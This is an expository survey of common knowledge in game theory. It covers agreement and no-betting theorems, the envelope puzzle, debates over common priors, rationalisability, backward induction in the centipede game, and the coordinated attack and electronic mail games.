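In the nine-state example, the two agents finish with the same cell. But agents can also agree while they still have different information that would be useful to both of them. Suppose i sees the toss of one fair coin and j sees the toss of another, and let x be 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. The four states are equally likely, and in the true one both coins landed heads. Agent i expects x to be 0, since the other coin is as likely to match as not, and so does j. Each would have expected 0 however their own coin had landed, so their opinions are common knowledge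 from the start, and they learn nothing by announcing them. If they told each other how their coins landed instead, they would both know that x was 1.

Suppose that x is what each member of a group would earn from a joint project. If they share only their expectations, they expect the project to break even and have no reason to undertake it. If they share what they saw, they can undertake it only when the coins match, and earn an average of 1/2 each. So a committee can be unanimous, and know it, and still make a worse decision than any one member would have made with everyone's information.

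Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, work out when it can be common knowledge that two people's probabilities for an event E coincide. There must be a finite event F at which it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether E has occurred, and this must still hold once F itself becomes common knowledge. The coins meet this condition when E is the event that they match and F is the set of all four states, because neither person can ever tell whether the coins match.

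In groups of more than two, agreement also depends on how people communicate. Bonanno and Nehring cite work by Parikh and Krasucki on groups in which each message goes privately from one member to another. The members can fail to agree at all, because the rest don't hear what any two members tell each other.

### The envelopes puzzle

The no-betting result applies when it is common knowledge that everybody is willing to bet. But people often have to decide whether to bet before they know who else is willing. Geanakoplos discusses a puzzle in which a father puts 10^n dollars in one envelope and 10^(n+1) dollars in another, where n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. He gives each of his two sons one of the envelopes at random. One son finds $10,000. The other envelope is equally likely to contain $1,000 or $100,000, so its expected value to him is $50,500. His brother finds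 $1,000, so the expected value of the other envelope to him is ($100 + $10,000)/2 = $5,050.

The father asks each son privately whether he would pay $1 to switch. Both say yes. He tells each what the other said and asks again, and both say yes again. The same happens a third time. When he asks a fourth time, the son with $1,000 says yes and the son with $10,000 says no.

Only a son with $10 million would refuse the first time, since he would know that he had the larger envelope. When both say yes, they learn that neither son has $10 million. A son with $1 million would then know that his brother had only $100,000, and would refuse the second time. So the second pair of yeses rules out $1 million, and the third rules out $100,000. The son with $10,000 then knows that his brother has $1,000.

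Before the first question, both sons knew that nobody had $10 million, and both knew that both knew it. But the son with $10,000 thought his brother might have $100,000. A brother with $100,000 would think the first son might have $1 million, and a son with $1 million would think his brother might have $10 million. Both sons' willingness to switch was therefore level-2 but not level-3 knowledge, like the presence of a red hat before the teacher's remark.

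Next, suppose that the father asks only once. Each son writes down his answer without hearing his brother's, saying yes costs $1, and they swap envelopes only if both say yes. Neither son's action is common knowledge, but if both reason perfectly and can rely on each other to do so, neither will say yes. A son with $10 million would say no. So a son with $1 million, who could then switch only with a brother who had $100,000, would also say no. The same reasoning applies to $100,000, then to $10,000, and so on down to $100. A son with $10 would like to switch, but he knows that his brother has $100 and will refuse, so saying yes would only lose him $1.

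Geanakoplos proves a general theorem of this kind. Suppose each agent has a safe action, such as refusing to bet, whose expected payoff is the same whatever the others do. Suppose also that the only combination of strategies that gives everybody at least their safe payoff on average is the one in which everybody always plays safe. Then in the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, everybody plays safe in every state. In equilibrium, each agent must do at least as well on average as she would by always playing safe, since she could do that instead. By assumption, this is possible only if everybody always plays safe. In the envelope example, switching only moves money between the sons and every yes costs a dollar, so if either son ever said yes, at least one would be worse off on average than if he had always refused.

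This non-speculation theorem needs common knowledge of two things. One is partitional reasoning, which means that everybody draws every inference that their information allows, and the other is optimisation, which means that everybody chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. It doesn't need common knowledge of actions, so it is stronger than the earlier result for the bets it covers. An example of Milgrom and Stokey's shows how much work the assumption about reasoning does. Agents i and j are considering a $1 bet, and the prior probabilities of the possible outcomes depend on a signal from 1 to 5:

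| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i would win | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| j would win | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent i's cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5}, and j's are {1}, {2,3} and {4,5}. The signal is 3. Naive agents both accept, since i's chance of winning is 0.20/0.30 = 2/3, and so is j's. Agents who think one step further also accept. Agent i reasons that j would accept at 3, and also at 4, where j would put its chance of winning at 5/9, so i learns nothing from j's acceptance. Agent j reasons the same way about i.

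Agents who follow the reasoning through either refuse the bet or become indifferent to it. Agent j would refuse at signal 1, so if i's cell is {1,2}, the bet can only happen at 2, where i would probably lose, and i refuses. For the same reason, j refuses in {4,5}. In {3,4}, i can then see that the bet will only happen at 3, where the chances are even, so the slightest risk aversion makes i refuse. Agent j is in the same position. At signal 3, each agent knows that both would be willing to bet on the naive reckoning, but neither knows that the other knows it.

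The theorem also depends on the stakes having a finite average. Suppose the father instead tosses a coin until it lands heads and uses the number of tosses as n. A son with $10,000 thinks his brother is twice as likely to have $1,000 as $100,000, so he expects the other envelope to contain $34,000. Whatever a son finds, he wants to switch. This is common knowledge from the start, and it remains so however many times the sons say yes. Both sons expect to gain from an exchange that costs them money overall. The proof relies on comparing finite averages, so it fails here because the average amount in an envelope is infinite.

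People do speculate, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in real markets. Errors in reasoning or different priors can lead people to bet.

### Is a common prior a reasonable assumption?

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of individual choice derives both from a person's own preferences. He also uses the agreement theorem to argue against the assumption, since a shared prior would rule out the public disagreements that apparently rational people often have. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, takes the other side. It observes that most intellectuals think disagreement is rational and are surprised to learn that theory often implies otherwise, and that the question depends on whether priors are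 common.

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies to Morris that the theorem requires both a shared prior and common knowledge of what that prior is. In his example, the states are the numbers 1 to 6, and two agents, Evens and Odds, assign probabilities to the number being even. Evens always gives every state the same prior probability. Her cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, so her probability for an even number is always 1/2. Odds has the cells {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. At 1, 2 and 3 he has the same prior as Evens, so his probability is 1/3. At 4, 5 and 6 he has a different prior, which gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other state 1/9. His probability for an even number is then (1/9 + 1/9)/(6/9), which is also 1/3. So it is common knowledge that Evens's probability is 1/2 and Odds's is 1/3, even at 1, 2 and 3, where they share a prior.

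At state 1, the two have the same prior, and both know it. But Odds can't rule out state 3, where Evens would think that Odds might have the other prior. Lederman thinks that scientists with the same training could likewise share a prior without having common knowledge that they do. The example doesn't contradict Aumann, since no single distribution over the six states could produce both agents' beliefs in all of them. But it weakens Morris's argument, because the usual defence of common priors, that people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, gives no reason to think that everybody knows what those beliefs would be.

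Another objection is to the idea of a prior itself. Card players all have the same information before the deal, but most situations have no such earlier stage, and the "states" are only the modeller's way of writing down what people believe about one another. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that the prior stage is meaningless on this reading, and that taking it literally is not Bayesian. Bonanno and Nehring interpret the common prior assumption without a prior stage. They show that, for two people, a weak version of it holds exactly when the two don't agree to disagree about any aspect of their beliefs in a very broad class that includes probabilities, expectations and best actions. This makes the assumption meaningful, but it also means that assuming a common prior comes close to assuming the conclusion of the agreement theorem.

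Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that assuming a common prior implies very little about beliefs of finite order, such as what i believes about what j believes about i's beliefs. In models with finitely many states, it requires only that the agents' priors give positive probability to the same states. This means, for instance, that i can't be certain both that a value is low and that j gives a low value no chance. But if the agents' priors meet this requirement, then however different they are, for any finite N there is a model with a common prior in which the agents' beliefs match those in the original model up to order N.

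In Lipman's example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks it is worth 1 with probability 2/3, and so values it at 4/3. A buyer thinks it is worth 1 with probability 1/3, and so values it at 5/3. If these beliefs are their priors, it is common knowledge that both would gain from a sale at 3/2. To match their beliefs with a common prior, Lipman makes copies of the two states. A small version has eight equally likely states. The asset is worth 1 in states a1 to a4 and 2 in states b1 to b4.

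- The owner's cells are {a1, a2, b1}, {a3, a4, b2} and {b3, b4}.
- The buyer's cells are {a1, b1, b2}, {a2, b3, b4} and {a3, a4}.

At a1, the owner values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer values it at 5/3, as before. Each knows that both have these valuations, but neither knows that the other knows it. The owner, for example, thinks the state might be a2. At a2, the buyer would think it might be b3, where the owner would know that the asset was worth 2. With more copies, the match with the original model extends to more levels of belief. The difference in priors has become a difference in information, and only higher-order beliefs have changed.

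So Lipman concludes that dropping the common prior is almost the same as dropping common knowledge. Asking the owner and the buyer about any fixed number of levels of their beliefs wouldn't reveal which had been dropped. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes the claim, sometimes made, that anything can happen without a common prior.

The two kinds of model can still lead to very different behaviour. With different priors, the sale at 3/2 goes ahead. In the eight-state model, the owner refuses to sell in {b3, b4}, and the buyer refuses to buy in {a3, a4}. The owner then also refuses in {a3, a4, b2}, because the buyer would agree only at b2, where the asset is worth 2. By the same reasoning, the buyer refuses in {a2, b3, b4}. So a sale can happen only at a1 or b1. The asset's average value across those two states is 3/2, exactly the price, which means nobody trades if trading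 has any cost.

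## What must agents know about one another's reasoning?

Lipman's owner and buyer fail to trade only if each can count on the other to think the refusals through. Many predictions in game theory likewise depend on what the players know about one another. They may know the game itself, meaning who the players are, what each can do, and what everyone gets from every combination of actions. They may know what each player actually does, as when the two detectives tell each other whom they will arrest. They may also know that everyone optimises and that everyone reasons partitionally, which are the assumptions behind the non-speculation theorem. Any of these four can be common knowledge without the others.

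Geanakoplos treats common knowledge of events, of actions, of optimisation and of "rationality" as separate hypotheses. By rationality he means partitional reasoning, whereas most other game theorists mean optimisation. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), for instance, in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player rational if he maximises his utility given his beliefs. An agent can optimise without reasoning partitionally. Suppose the third girl in the hats puzzle learns nothing from the other girls' passes because it doesn't occur to her to ask why they passed. Her reasoning isn't partitional, but she still optimises when she passes too, since a guess is too risky given her beliefs.

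### Deleting actions round by round

An action, or a random mixture of actions, *strictly dominates* another action if it gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. A player who optimises never takes a strictly dominated action. Any other action is optimal for some belief about what the other players will do, so optimisation alone rules out only the strictly dominated actions.

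If a player also knows that the others optimise, she can ignore their dominated actions. Some of her own actions that were good only as replies to those may now be dominated in the smaller game that remains, so she can delete them in a second round. If she knows that the others know that everyone optimises, she knows that they have gone through the second round too, which may allow her a third.

Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, proved that a player who optimises, and who has N levels of knowledge that everyone optimises, takes an action that survives N + 1 rounds of deletion. Optimising accounts for one round, and each level of knowledge adds another. The proof is by induction on N. Any action she thinks another player might take must be a best reply to beliefs that already exclude everything deleted so far, so her own best reply survives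 one round more than theirs. Conversely, for every action that survives N + 1 rounds, there are beliefs with N levels of knowledge that make it optimal, so another round of deletion requires another level of knowledge.

If optimisation is common knowledge, the rounds of elimination continue until no more actions can be removed. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately described the result in 1984 and called the surviving actions *rationalisable*. They also assumed that each player thinks of the others as acting independently. Tan and Werlang get exactly their version by making independence common knowledge as well. This matters only with three or more players, since only then can a player suspect that two opponents' choices are connected. Brandenburger and Dekel proved a similar result in 1987. In most of this work, to "know" something means to give it probability 1, so a player can still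 be wrong.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100 and receives a penalty equal to the distance between her number and two thirds of the average of the other players' numbers. That average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 66⅔. Any higher guess brings a larger penalty than 66⅔ would, whatever the others guess, so an optimising player avoids it.

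| Round | What the player must know about the others | Highest guess left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 66.7 |
| 2 | they optimise | 44.4 |
| 3 | they know that everyone optimises | 29.6 |
| 4 | they know that everyone knows that everyone optimises | 19.8 |
| 11 | ten levels of this kind | 1.2 |

Each round multiplies the highest remaining guess by two thirds. Some positive guesses are left after any finite number of rounds, and 0 is the only one that survives them all. (If the players can name only whole numbers, 1 survives too, because it is the nearest whole number to two thirds of 1.)

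Suppose a player says 40 because she expects everyone else to say 60, and thinks they will say 60 because they expect everyone else to say 90. Nobody who optimises would say 90, since it is the best guess only if the others average 135. So her guess is consistent with her knowing that the others optimise, but not with her knowing that they know this about one another. This is why 40 survives the second round in the table but not the third. A guess of 0 is best only for a player who expects the others to say 0 as well.

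In the more familiar version, a single prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Optimisation alone then excludes much less. A player who is certain that everyone else will say 100 wins with 80 just as surely as with 66, so 80 is an optimal guess for her. To get the same rounds as in the table, one must also delete *weakly* dominated guesses, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, argue that repeated deletion of this kind does not follow from common knowledge of optimisation, even for cautious players who treat nothing as impossible.

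### Why the result need not be an equilibrium

The guessing game is unusual in that the deletions leave a single action. In many games, such as Chicken, they remove nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Chicken, two drivers, Joanna and Lizzi, head towards each other. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one does, she gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0.

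Suppose Lizzi thinks that Joanna will give way with probability p. She expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 from giving way and 4p from driving on, so she drives on if p is above 2/3. If Joanna thinks the same about Lizzi, they both drive on and both get 0. Each was wrong about the other, but she acted optimally given what she expected, and she can find a good reason for that expectation, and so on through all the levels. This outcome can therefore occur even when it is common knowledge that both optimise.

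In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually follow. Common knowledge of optimisation requires every belief to be reasonable, but it doesn't require any to be correct.

A common prior brings the players' beliefs closer together. Aumann proved in 1987 that players who have a common prior and optimise in every state play a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each acts on private information that may be correlated with the others'. In the encyclopedia's example, a friend hides a pea at random under one of three shells and privately advises each driver according to where it is. If it is under the first shell, he tells both to give way; if under the second, only Lizzi; and if under the third, only Joanna. A driver told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or drive on, so she expects 5/2 from taking the advice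 and 2 from ignoring it. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will give way. Both therefore follow the advice, never crash, and earn 3 each on average.

### When beliefs form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger ask how little players need to know to be in a Nash equilibrium. If every player optimises, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices are an equilibrium, because each choice is a best reply to the others. No player needs to know anything about what the others know. In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin each know what the other will do and are in equilibrium, although Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin doesn't optimise.

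Usually, though, players don't know what the others will do. Many games have an equilibrium only in *mixed* strategies, which assign a probability to each action. One example is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. Game theorists traditionally interpreted a mixed strategy as deliberate randomisation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), its interpretation is controversial. Aumann and Brandenburger adopt the other main reading, in which every player chooses a definite action and the probabilities describe another player's uncertainty about it. They call this uncertainty a *conjecture*.

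For two players, they prove that if the payoffs, the players' optimisation and the two conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

- Take any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose.
- Colin knows her payoffs, knows her conjecture about him, and knows that she optimises. So the action must be a best reply to her conjecture.
- Likewise, every action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose is a best reply to his conjecture.
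- So each conjecture gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, which is what a mixed equilibrium requires.

In Chicken, these conditions hold if each driver gives the other a 2/3 chance of giving way and both know this. Each then expects a payoff of 8/3 from either action. The pair of conjectures is in equilibrium, but the drivers may still both drive on and crash.

The theorem doesn't use common knowledge, which went against what many game theorists had written. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, for example, wrote in 1989 that traditional analysis takes the equilibrium strategies to be common knowledge. Aumann wrote in 1987 that common knowledge of the model underlies all of game theory, but he and Brandenburger took this back in their 1995 article.

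With three or more players, the conditions are a common prior, mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of optimisation, and *common* knowledge of the conjectures. The common prior and common knowledge remove two difficulties that don't arise with two players. Colin and a third player, Matt, could otherwise have different conjectures about Rowena, and Matt could think that Rowena's and Colin's choices are connected. Colin and Matt must agree about Rowena for the same reason that people can't agree to disagree. Rowena's conjecture about the other two is the same throughout the relevant public event, whichever action she takes there, so her action gives no information about theirs. This is true of each player, so the conjectures treat everyone's choices as independent.

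No finite number of levels of knowledge can replace common knowledge. Suppose Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt bets on them. He can choose W, which pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't, or E, which pays him 2 for certain. In the only Nash equilibrium, a match has probability 1/2, so W is worth 3/2 and Matt chooses E. Now suppose there are three possible situations, with prior probabilities in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. Rowena and Colin know which one they are in, and in each of them the coins are as likely to match as not. One of Matt's information cells contains the matches in situation 1 and the mismatches in situation 2. Another contains the matches in situation 2 and the mismatches in situation 3. In both cells, a match is three times as likely as a mismatch, so W is worth 9/4 and he chooses it. If the coins match in situation 2, everyone optimises and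 knows everyone's conjectures, and any two players agree about the remaining one, but these conjectures aren't an equilibrium. Adding more situations gives the same result for any finite number of levels of knowledge.

The common prior is necessary too. Without it, Matt might believe, for no reason the others share, that the coins match with probability 3/4. The conjectures can then be common knowledge, and he will still choose W.

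Later authors used weaker assumptions. In 2009, Barelli replaced the common prior with a weaker consistency requirement on beliefs about actions, which removed the need for common knowledge of the conjectures. In 2014, Bach and Tsakas imposed conditions only on certain pairs of players, which don't even imply that everyone knows that everyone optimises.

Knowing what someone else expects of you is still a lot to ask. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects from her. They don't want to make too much of this example, and it gives only mutual knowledge, since the salesman may not realise that she knows. Dekel and Gul are dissatisfied with this kind of justification for Nash equilibrium, partly because they doubt the common prior assumption.

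### Backward induction

When players move in turn and see each other's moves, they can reason backward from the last move. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both would gain if each helped the other with the harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no reason to return the favour once his own is harvested. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose part of their crop.

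Robert Rosenthal's *centipede game* stretches the argument out. Ann and Bob take turns either to stop the game or to go on. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses payoffs which, with four moves, are these:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
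| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Bob would stop at move 4 to get 6 instead of 5. Ann would therefore stop at move 3 to get 4 instead of 3, Bob would stop at move 2 to get 4 instead of 3, and Ann stops at move 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, though they could have got 6 and 5. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that in every game of this kind, where players move in turn and see all earlier moves, common knowledge of optimisation leads to the backward induction outcome. His definition requires players to optimise at every point where they might have to move, including points they know the game will never reach.

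Philip Reny, Ken Binmore and Cristina Bicchieri had already objected to this kind of reasoning. Suppose Ann goes on at move 1. Common knowledge of optimisation rules this out, so Bob has to give up something he thought he knew, and the assumption doesn't determine what. He might decide that Ann is someone who goes on. If he thinks the chance that she will go on again is above 1/3, he expects more than 4 from going on himself, because he will get 6 if she does and 3 if she doesn't. If Ann thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that he will react like this, she does better to go on at move 1 and stop at move 3 than to stop at once. Binmore thinks it is generally accepted that rational players need not stick to backward induction after such a deviation.

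Backward induction may work better when the players know less. In the four-move game, it is enough that each player knows the game and optimises on their own turn, and that Ann knows at move 1 that Bob knows that she knows that he will optimise at move 4. If they know no more than this, Bob can explain a surprising first move by supposing that Ann lacked the highest of these levels of knowledge, keep the rest of his beliefs, and stop at move 2 as planned. Common knowledge rules out this explanation. Bicchieri concludes that backward induction can fail if players have too many levels of knowledge for the length of the game, as well as too few. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that assuming common knowledge makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point in the game, and that the solution doesn't need the assumption. The solution does need each player to expect the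 others to optimise at later moves, whatever they did earlier. The objection therefore depends on whether one apparent mistake is evidence that more will follow.

Aumann thinks the objection is unsound, but in 1998 he gave a proof for the centipede game that avoids it. He assumes only common knowledge, at the start, that players optimise at the moves they reach. Let m be the last move that the game reaches in any state consistent with this assumption, and suppose that m is later than move 1. In a state where the game reaches m, the player at the move before m knows that the game won't go past m, so she knows that if she goes on, her opponent will stop at once. She would get 1 more by stopping first, so by going on she fails to optimise, which contradicts the assumption. So m is move 1, and Ann stops immediately. The proof doesn't involve what anybody would do at a move that the game never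 reaches. But it relies on the payoffs of the centipede, and Aumann points out that the weaker assumption doesn't give backward induction in every game.

Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "know". If knowledge can't be false, Ann never goes on in a state where optimisation is common knowledge, so Bob never faces the surprise. If knowing only means giving probability 1, Bob can be certain that Ann will stop and turn out to be wrong. Dekel and Gul think common certainty of this kind is the most natural assumption. They show that it allows the strategies that survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies followed by any number of rounds of deleting strictly dominated ones. In the four-move game, this rules out only going on at move 3 or move 4. Bob may be certain that Ann will stop at once. He then expects to get 1 whatever he plans to do later, so he loses nothing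 by planning to go on at move 2. Ann may therefore expect him to go on, and the game can last until move 3.

### Knowing one another's strategies

An agent who knows that others optimise can narrow down what they will do, and one who knows their strategies can also learn information from their actions. Logics for reasoning about strategies have mostly assumed either that no agent knows another's strategy or that all strategies are common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, present a logic that covers the cases in between. Their model contains a list of sequences of agents, and if the sequence a, b, c is on the list, then a knows that b knows c's strategy.

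They illustrate it with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players can give one another few hints and must play the cards of each colour in order, starting with a 1. In a simplified situation, *a* can see that *b*, who plays next, has a 1 and that *c*, who plays after *b*, has a 2. A hint to *b* would get the 1 played. But *a*'s strategy is to tell *c* about the 2 if *b* has a 1, and otherwise to tell *b* that she has no 1.

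- If b knows this strategy, she sees a give c a hint and infers that she herself has a 1. She plays it, c can then play the 2, and one hint has produced two plays.
- If b doesn't know the strategy, the hint to c tells her nothing about her own hand.
- If b knows the strategy but a doesn't know that she does, b would still make the right inference, but a can't rely on it and has no safe reason to give the hint to c.

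Cooperation here requires one level of knowledge from b and two from a, but agreement on a common value requires more. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's second case, a has the number 0 and b has the number 1, they have told each other so, and both numbers are common knowledge. To agree on one of the numbers, they must have common knowledge of which one was chosen. Agent a picks the smaller number without announcing it, so the choice is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is. If some level of knowledge about the strategy is missing, the corresponding level of knowledge about the choice is missing too. For example, if a doesn't know that b knows the strategy, then a doesn't know that b knows that the choice is 0.

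## Why is any finite number of levels of shared knowledge not enough?

In the Hanabi example, players could save a hint with one or two levels of knowledge about a strategy. Other kinds of cooperation seem to need more levels than any exchange of messages can provide. The best-known case is the *coordinated attack problem*, which the computer scientist Jim Gray named in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops overlooking a valley where the enemy waits. The first division's general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack at dawn, they win. Otherwise, any division that attacks is defeated. The generals can communicate only through messengers who cross the valley, where the enemy may capture any of them.

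Morris and Shin (1996) show in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that no plan can ensure that nobody ever attacks a prepared enemy, that neither division ever attacks alone, and that the two divisions sometimes attack together. Suppose such a plan existed. Of all the nights on which it leads to an attack, take one on which the fewest messengers get through, and consider the last messenger to arrive. The general who sent him hears nothing more that night, so he can't tell whether the message arrived. He would therefore have attacked even if the enemy had captured the messenger. The other general would then have had to attack as well, because the plan never lets one division attack alone. But then there would be an attack with one fewer messenger getting through, which contradicts the assumption that this night had the fewest.

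The only way to avoid this is to attack on a night when no messenger gets through. The second general then knows nothing about the enemy, so he would also attack when the enemy was prepared, which the plan forbids.

Each message that arrives adds to what the generals know about each other. After the first message, both know that the enemy is unprepared. After the reply, the first general knows that the second knows it. But whoever sent the latest message does not know whether it arrived, so some level of knowledge is always missing. Agents who must act at exactly the same moment need every level.

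### Two pilots

The generals will not accept any risk of attacking alone. Geanakoplos calculates this risk for two pilots who want to attack together, when each message between them is lost with probability p. In the simplest plan, the first pilot sends one message and attacks, and the second attacks only if the message arrives. If p is 0.1, they attack together with probability 0.9, and the first attacks alone with probability 0.1.

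The first pilot may prefer to attack only after receiving an acknowledgement, while the second attacks on receiving the message. Both messages arrive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, only the acknowledgement is lost, and the second pilot attacks alone. With probability 0.1, the first message is lost and nobody attacks.

Longer plans work in the same way, with each pilot attacking only after receiving every message that he is waiting for:

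| Messages required | Both attack | One attacks alone | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

If the plan requires n messages, the pilots attack together only when all n arrive, which has probability (1 − p)^n. One of them attacks alone when only the last message is lost, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). Each extra acknowledgement therefore makes a joint attack less likely, and it doesn't make attacking any safer. Given that at least one pilot attacks, the chance that he is alone is always p, because the sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Adding an acknowledgement moves this risk from one pilot to the other.

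Repeating a message is much more useful than confirming it. If the first pilot sent three copies and then attacked, and losses were independent, he would attack alone only if all three were lost, which has probability 0.001.

### The electronic mail game

The pilots follow an agreed plan. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the problem into a game in which each person decides what to do after the messages have stopped. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, calls the players Rowena and Colin. Each chooses A or B, and they are playing one of two games. Game a has a probability above 1/2, and the payoffs are as follows, with L greater than M and M greater than 0:

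| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game a | M each | 0 each | 0 for the one who chose A, −L for the one who chose B |
| Game b | 0 each | M each | 0 for the one who chose A, −L for the one who chose B |

In de Jaegher's story, A means staying at home and B means going to the cinema, and in game b the good film is at the cinema. The loss from going alone, L, is larger than the gain from seeing the film together, M. So in game b, B is worth choosing only if the chance that the other player also chooses it is above L/(L + M), which is more than half.

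Only Rowena learns which game they are playing. If it is game b, her computer automatically sends a message to Colin's, and each computer replies to every message it receives. Each message has probability p of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

Rubinstein proved that there is only one equilibrium in which Rowena chooses A in game a. In that equilibrium, both players choose A whatever number they see. The proof goes up through the numbers one player at a time:

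- **Rowena sees 0.** She knows that it is game a, and chooses A.
- **Colin sees 0.** Either it is game a, or it is game b and the first message went missing. Game a was already the more likely, so he thinks there is more than a 1/2 chance that it is game a and Rowena is choosing A. Choosing B would cost him L in that case and earn him at most M otherwise. Since L is greater than M, he would lose on average. Choosing A never costs him anything, so he chooses A.
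- **Rowena sees 1.** She knows that it is game b. Either her message went missing, which had probability p, or it arrived and Colin's reply went missing, which had probability (1 − p)p. The chance that her message went missing is therefore 1/(2 − p), which is more than half. If it did, Colin sees 0 and chooses A. So B would again lose her money on average, and she chooses A.
- **Colin sees 1.** Either his reply went missing and Rowena sees 1, or it arrived and her next message went missing. The odds are the same as hers were, and Rowena chooses A when she sees 1, so he chooses A as well.

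The same step works for every later number. A player who sees any number above 0 thinks it more likely than not that their own last message went missing. If it did, the other player sees a number that the proof has already covered, and chooses A. With p = 0.1, M = 1 and L = 2, the chance that the last message went missing is 10/19. B then has an expected payoff of at most 9/19 − 20/19 = −11/19, while A gives 0.

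The numbers on the screens measure how much the players know. If Rowena sees 2, she knows that Colin knows it is game b. If she sees 3, she knows that he knows that she knows that he knows, and so on. The computers send 1/p messages on average before one fails. If one message in a million went missing, the computers would typically exchange hundreds of thousands of messages, and both players would still choose A.

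If game b were common knowledge, however, both could choose B and earn M. The best outcome they can reach in game b is therefore 0 for every finite number of levels of knowledge, and M only when the game is common knowledge. In the hats puzzle, by contrast, three levels of knowledge that there was a red hat would have been enough for three girls.

The levels describe what a player is certain of, but whether she chooses B also depends on what she thinks is likely. After a million messages, Rowena is certain of a very long statement about what Colin knows. She still thinks it is more likely than not that he is one step behind her, which is enough to make him choose A.

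### How much depends on the messages?

Rubinstein himself found the result highly counterintuitive, as Lederman (2017) recalls in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. Part of the explanation is that each player bears the losses from their own mistakes. Morris and Shin consider generals who communicate as Rowena and Colin do but can rely on each other to follow a plan. When messages rarely go missing, their best plan is for the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for the second to attack if he has received at least one message. But the first general won't want to follow this plan if he gets no reply, since he will think that his message probably went missing and that he would be attacking alone. If the second general expects this, he will hesitate too. Morris and Shin point out that attacks become possible again if the generals can bind themselves in advance, or if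 they share the same aims and the enemy is sufficiently likely to be unprepared.

Shared aims can help players coordinate in the mail game even when the messages and the levels of knowledge stay the same. Take p = 0.1, M = 1 and L = 2, but suppose that whenever the players choose differently in game b, both lose 2, instead of only the one who chose B. Suppose also that Colin chooses B whenever he has received a message. If Rowena sees 1, she still expects −11/19 from B, but she now expects −18/19 from A, because there is a 9/19 chance that Colin has chosen B. So she chooses B, and they coordinate in 90% of the cases when it is game b.

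The endless confirmations are the other part of the explanation. Morris and Shin call this protocol "artificial and foolish", and compare it with one in which Rowena's computer sends a single message and Colin's never replies. In one equilibrium of the simpler version, Rowena chooses B in game b, and Colin chooses B if the message arrives. With the same numbers, Rowena expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from B, and Colin, if he gets the message, is certain that she has chosen it. They again coordinate in 90% of the cases, although Rowena never knows that Colin knows which game it is. The players have fewer levels of knowledge than after a long exchange, but they do better because Rowena is 90% sure that Colin will join her.

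A mediator could help in a similar way. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, the mediator informs both players directly, instead of telling one who must then tell the other. If messages are lost rarely enough, the players can coordinate on B with only mutual knowledge of the game. Suppose that in game b the mediator sends each player one message, and each message is lost independently with probability p. A player who receives hers thinks there is a 1 − p chance that the other received his, so with M = 1 and L = 2, B is worth choosing when p is below 1/3.

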